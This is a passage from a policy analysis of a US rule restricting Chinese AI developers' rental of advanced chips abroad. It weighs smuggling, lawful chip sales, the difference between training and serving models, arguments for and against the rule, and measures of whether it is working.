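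Smuggling is a worse alternative for Washington. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Pilz and Heim's rate of 750 H100s per megawatt, that is about 1.1 million H100s, nearly as many as Chinese companies rent abroad. The conversion is rough because newer chips do more computing per watt, but the result is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power. If smugglers could expand a trade that large, it could replace a meaningful share of lost rentals.

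SemiAnalysis relies partly on trade statistics, which need careful interpretation. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The gap therefore shows that servers reach China through other countries, but many may be ordinary servers that need no licence. The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server.

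Developers could also go back to buying chips lawfully. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that US policy could allow sales of up to a million chips to China, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of China's own output that year. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a million of them would replace most of what Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing has blocked H200s at the border to protect its chipmakers. If the loss of rentals led Beijing to let them in, US policy would have moved the computing power into China.

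### Training and serving

A restriction on large clusters should reduce training more than the use of finished models. Training one model at several sites is slow because the updates that the chips exchange are so large. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 6 terabytes. Two sites with a connection of 100 gigabits per second would need eight minutes to send it:

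6,000 gigabytes ÷ 12.5 gigabytes per second = 480 seconds

A run with 100,000 such exchanges would take about 18 months to send the updates alone. Researchers have developed methods that exchange updates much less often, so this obstacle may shrink. For now, though, a single large cluster is far more practical.

Serving users is easier to divide because each question can go to a separate copy of the model. Finished models are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a 3-trillion-parameter model would take up 1.5 terabytes. Three servers with eight H100s each have 1.92 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy and some working space. A host with 757 H100s for Chinese customers could run 31 copies without a licence. Moonshot was seeking 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. To get them without a licence, it would need 25 hosts if the chips were B200s or 37 if they were B300s, and it would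 have to be each host's only restricted customer.

This carries some legal risk because the threshold also applies to linked data centres, as Jones Day notes. BIS could clarify whether unrelated hosts become "linked" when a developer sends each question to whichever is least busy.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and serve users from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would partly undo the restriction on training, because every chip that serves users in Europe can free a chip in China for training, if the chip in China is suitable. Post-training often requires a model to generate millions of practice answers, which small hosts could produce separately. A limit on cluster size therefore strongly restricts pretraining but only weakly restricts a developer's total computing power.

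### The case for restricting rental

Supporters of restricting hosts argue that a rented chip gives a developer nearly the same capability as a bought one. Moonshot is good evidence for this, since it rents its computing power, prefers overseas providers and has still built models that compete with American ones. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI, it makes little sense to stop Moonshot from buying 5,000 chips while letting it rent them in a neighboring country.

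Critics reply that possession of chips matters for some purposes. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site. But restricting possession does little about models that a military or intelligence agency could train abroad and then run at home.

Supporters also have to be consistent about chip sales. If access to an H200 in Johor is dangerous, selling a million of them to China seems at least as dangerous. Sinocism's *Kim visit ends; PBoC on AI financing; Nvidia-gate* reports that in December Huang repeated to the Senate Banking Committee his view that Nvidia should be able to sell older chips to China. Approving such sales on a large scale would remove much of the reason for restricting rentals.

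A second argument, from Tan, is that blocking rentals would give Washington more to bargain with by making licensed chip sales more valuable to China. Beijing's refusal of H200s suggests that this leverage was weak while rentals were available. It may be stronger now, though using it would mean allowing chip sales that restore some of China's lost computing power.

### The case against restricting rental

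The best argument against restriction is that the United States can monitor rented chips and cut off access to them, which it can't do with chips in China. Patel, Doug and colleagues list both among the benefits of the old arrangement in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026). Tan adds that US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers.

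But Chinese developers mostly rented from foreign hosts, where the United States could see much less. Its agencies had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and still had not publicly established how many chips the company had. Cutting off a customer also comes too late if training has finished. The engineers who flew home from Malaysia with their model's parameters would have kept the model even if the host had closed their account the next day.

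Marc Seal, who runs the AI company Sortium, proposed a stricter form of rental in DC Journal in January 2026. Hosts would verify users, log their access and submit to inspections and audits of chip serial numbers. He also wrote that there was no evidence anything had gone wrong, which looks too confident after Megaspeed. His proposal is still good, and BIS could adopt it through the new rule by licensing hosts that accept these conditions. That would preserve much of the intelligence value of rentals but also let Chinese developers keep training on the chips.

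Tan raises a related objection: the United States can use a cutoff only once. If it acts before Chinese AI is very dangerous, it may have no comparable threat left when it needs one. The reply is that waiting is also risky, because each model trained on rented chips helps its developer build the next. Licensing makes the choice less final, since BIS can approve more or less computing power as circumstances change.

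Restriction also costs hosts revenue. The losses could be serious for individual companies in Southeast Asia, and American chip and server makers lose sales too. Supporters can fairly answer that good chips are scarce, so someone else will want them, but a half-empty data center in Johor can't be moved to where other customers are.

The argument that Chinese chipmakers will gain customers is weaker in the short term, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Chris McGuire, the former US official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Beijing was also already promoting domestic chips when rentals were still allowed. But the rule gives developers such as Moonshot, which had relied on Nvidia, a new reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first and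 China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Both could happen, so the case for restriction depends partly on how much more the next few years matter than the following decade.

China could also retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after the United States extended its controls to Chinese subsidiaries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" after the remote access rule. According to Sinocism, a meaningful response is unlikely until after Xi and Trump meet in Miami.

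### Commercial interests in the dispute

Nvidia benefits from rentals because hosts buy its chips to serve Chinese customers. Its claim that access keeps China dependent on American technology may be right, but the company would have a reason to make it even if it were wrong. American cloud companies lose Chinese customers at their foreign sites, but they can offer those customers machines in the United States and face fewer licence requirements than their rivals in Southeast Asia.

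American model developers gain if Chinese competitors have less computing power. Tan notes that supporters of restrictions openly use this argument, since cheaper Chinese models could take customers from companies that have spent billions on their own. Patel and colleagues say that slower releases of downloadable Chinese models would hurt the many American start-ups that rely on them. SemiAnalysis sells data about chip shipments, and Seal's company could benefit from cheap computing power. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

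### How to tell whether the rule is working

BIS didn't say how much computing power the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without an official estimate, outsiders have several partial measures.

| Measure | What is public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese capacity abroad | Epoch AI tracks large sites; ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress estimate totals | Small hosts and hidden customers are easy to miss |
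| Rental prices | Market data firms publish general prices for common chips | These don't show what Chinese customers pay |
| Size of training runs | Epoch AI estimates the computing used for many published models | Developers often don't disclose enough for a good estimate |
| Smuggling prices | Occasional press reports | There are few sales to compare |

The most direct measure of a restriction's effect is how much computing capacity China rents abroad. Rentals' share of China's computing power could fall just because Huawei had made more chips, so it is better to compare the amount rented with the Institute for Progress's earlier forecast for the end of 2027, and then check whether access had moved to smuggling, licensed sales or rentals in the United States.

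Prices could help to show whether Chinese customers have lost access to computing power or found it elsewhere. If they have to pay much more than others for the same chips, they probably have few alternatives. Moonshot's 50% deposit was a sign of this even before the rule. The price of smuggled hardware in China should also rise if developers are short of computing power. But it could stay flat for a while if desperate hosts are selling their chips to smugglers, so a flat price wouldn't show that the rule had failed to reduce rentals.

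The size of training runs for new flagship models will take longest to measure, but it is closest to what the rule is meant to change. Kimi K4 alone won't settle the question. If Moonshot and Alibaba, which depend heavily on foreign hosts, fall behind DeepSeek over several releases, that would be fairly good evidence that losing those hosts mattered.
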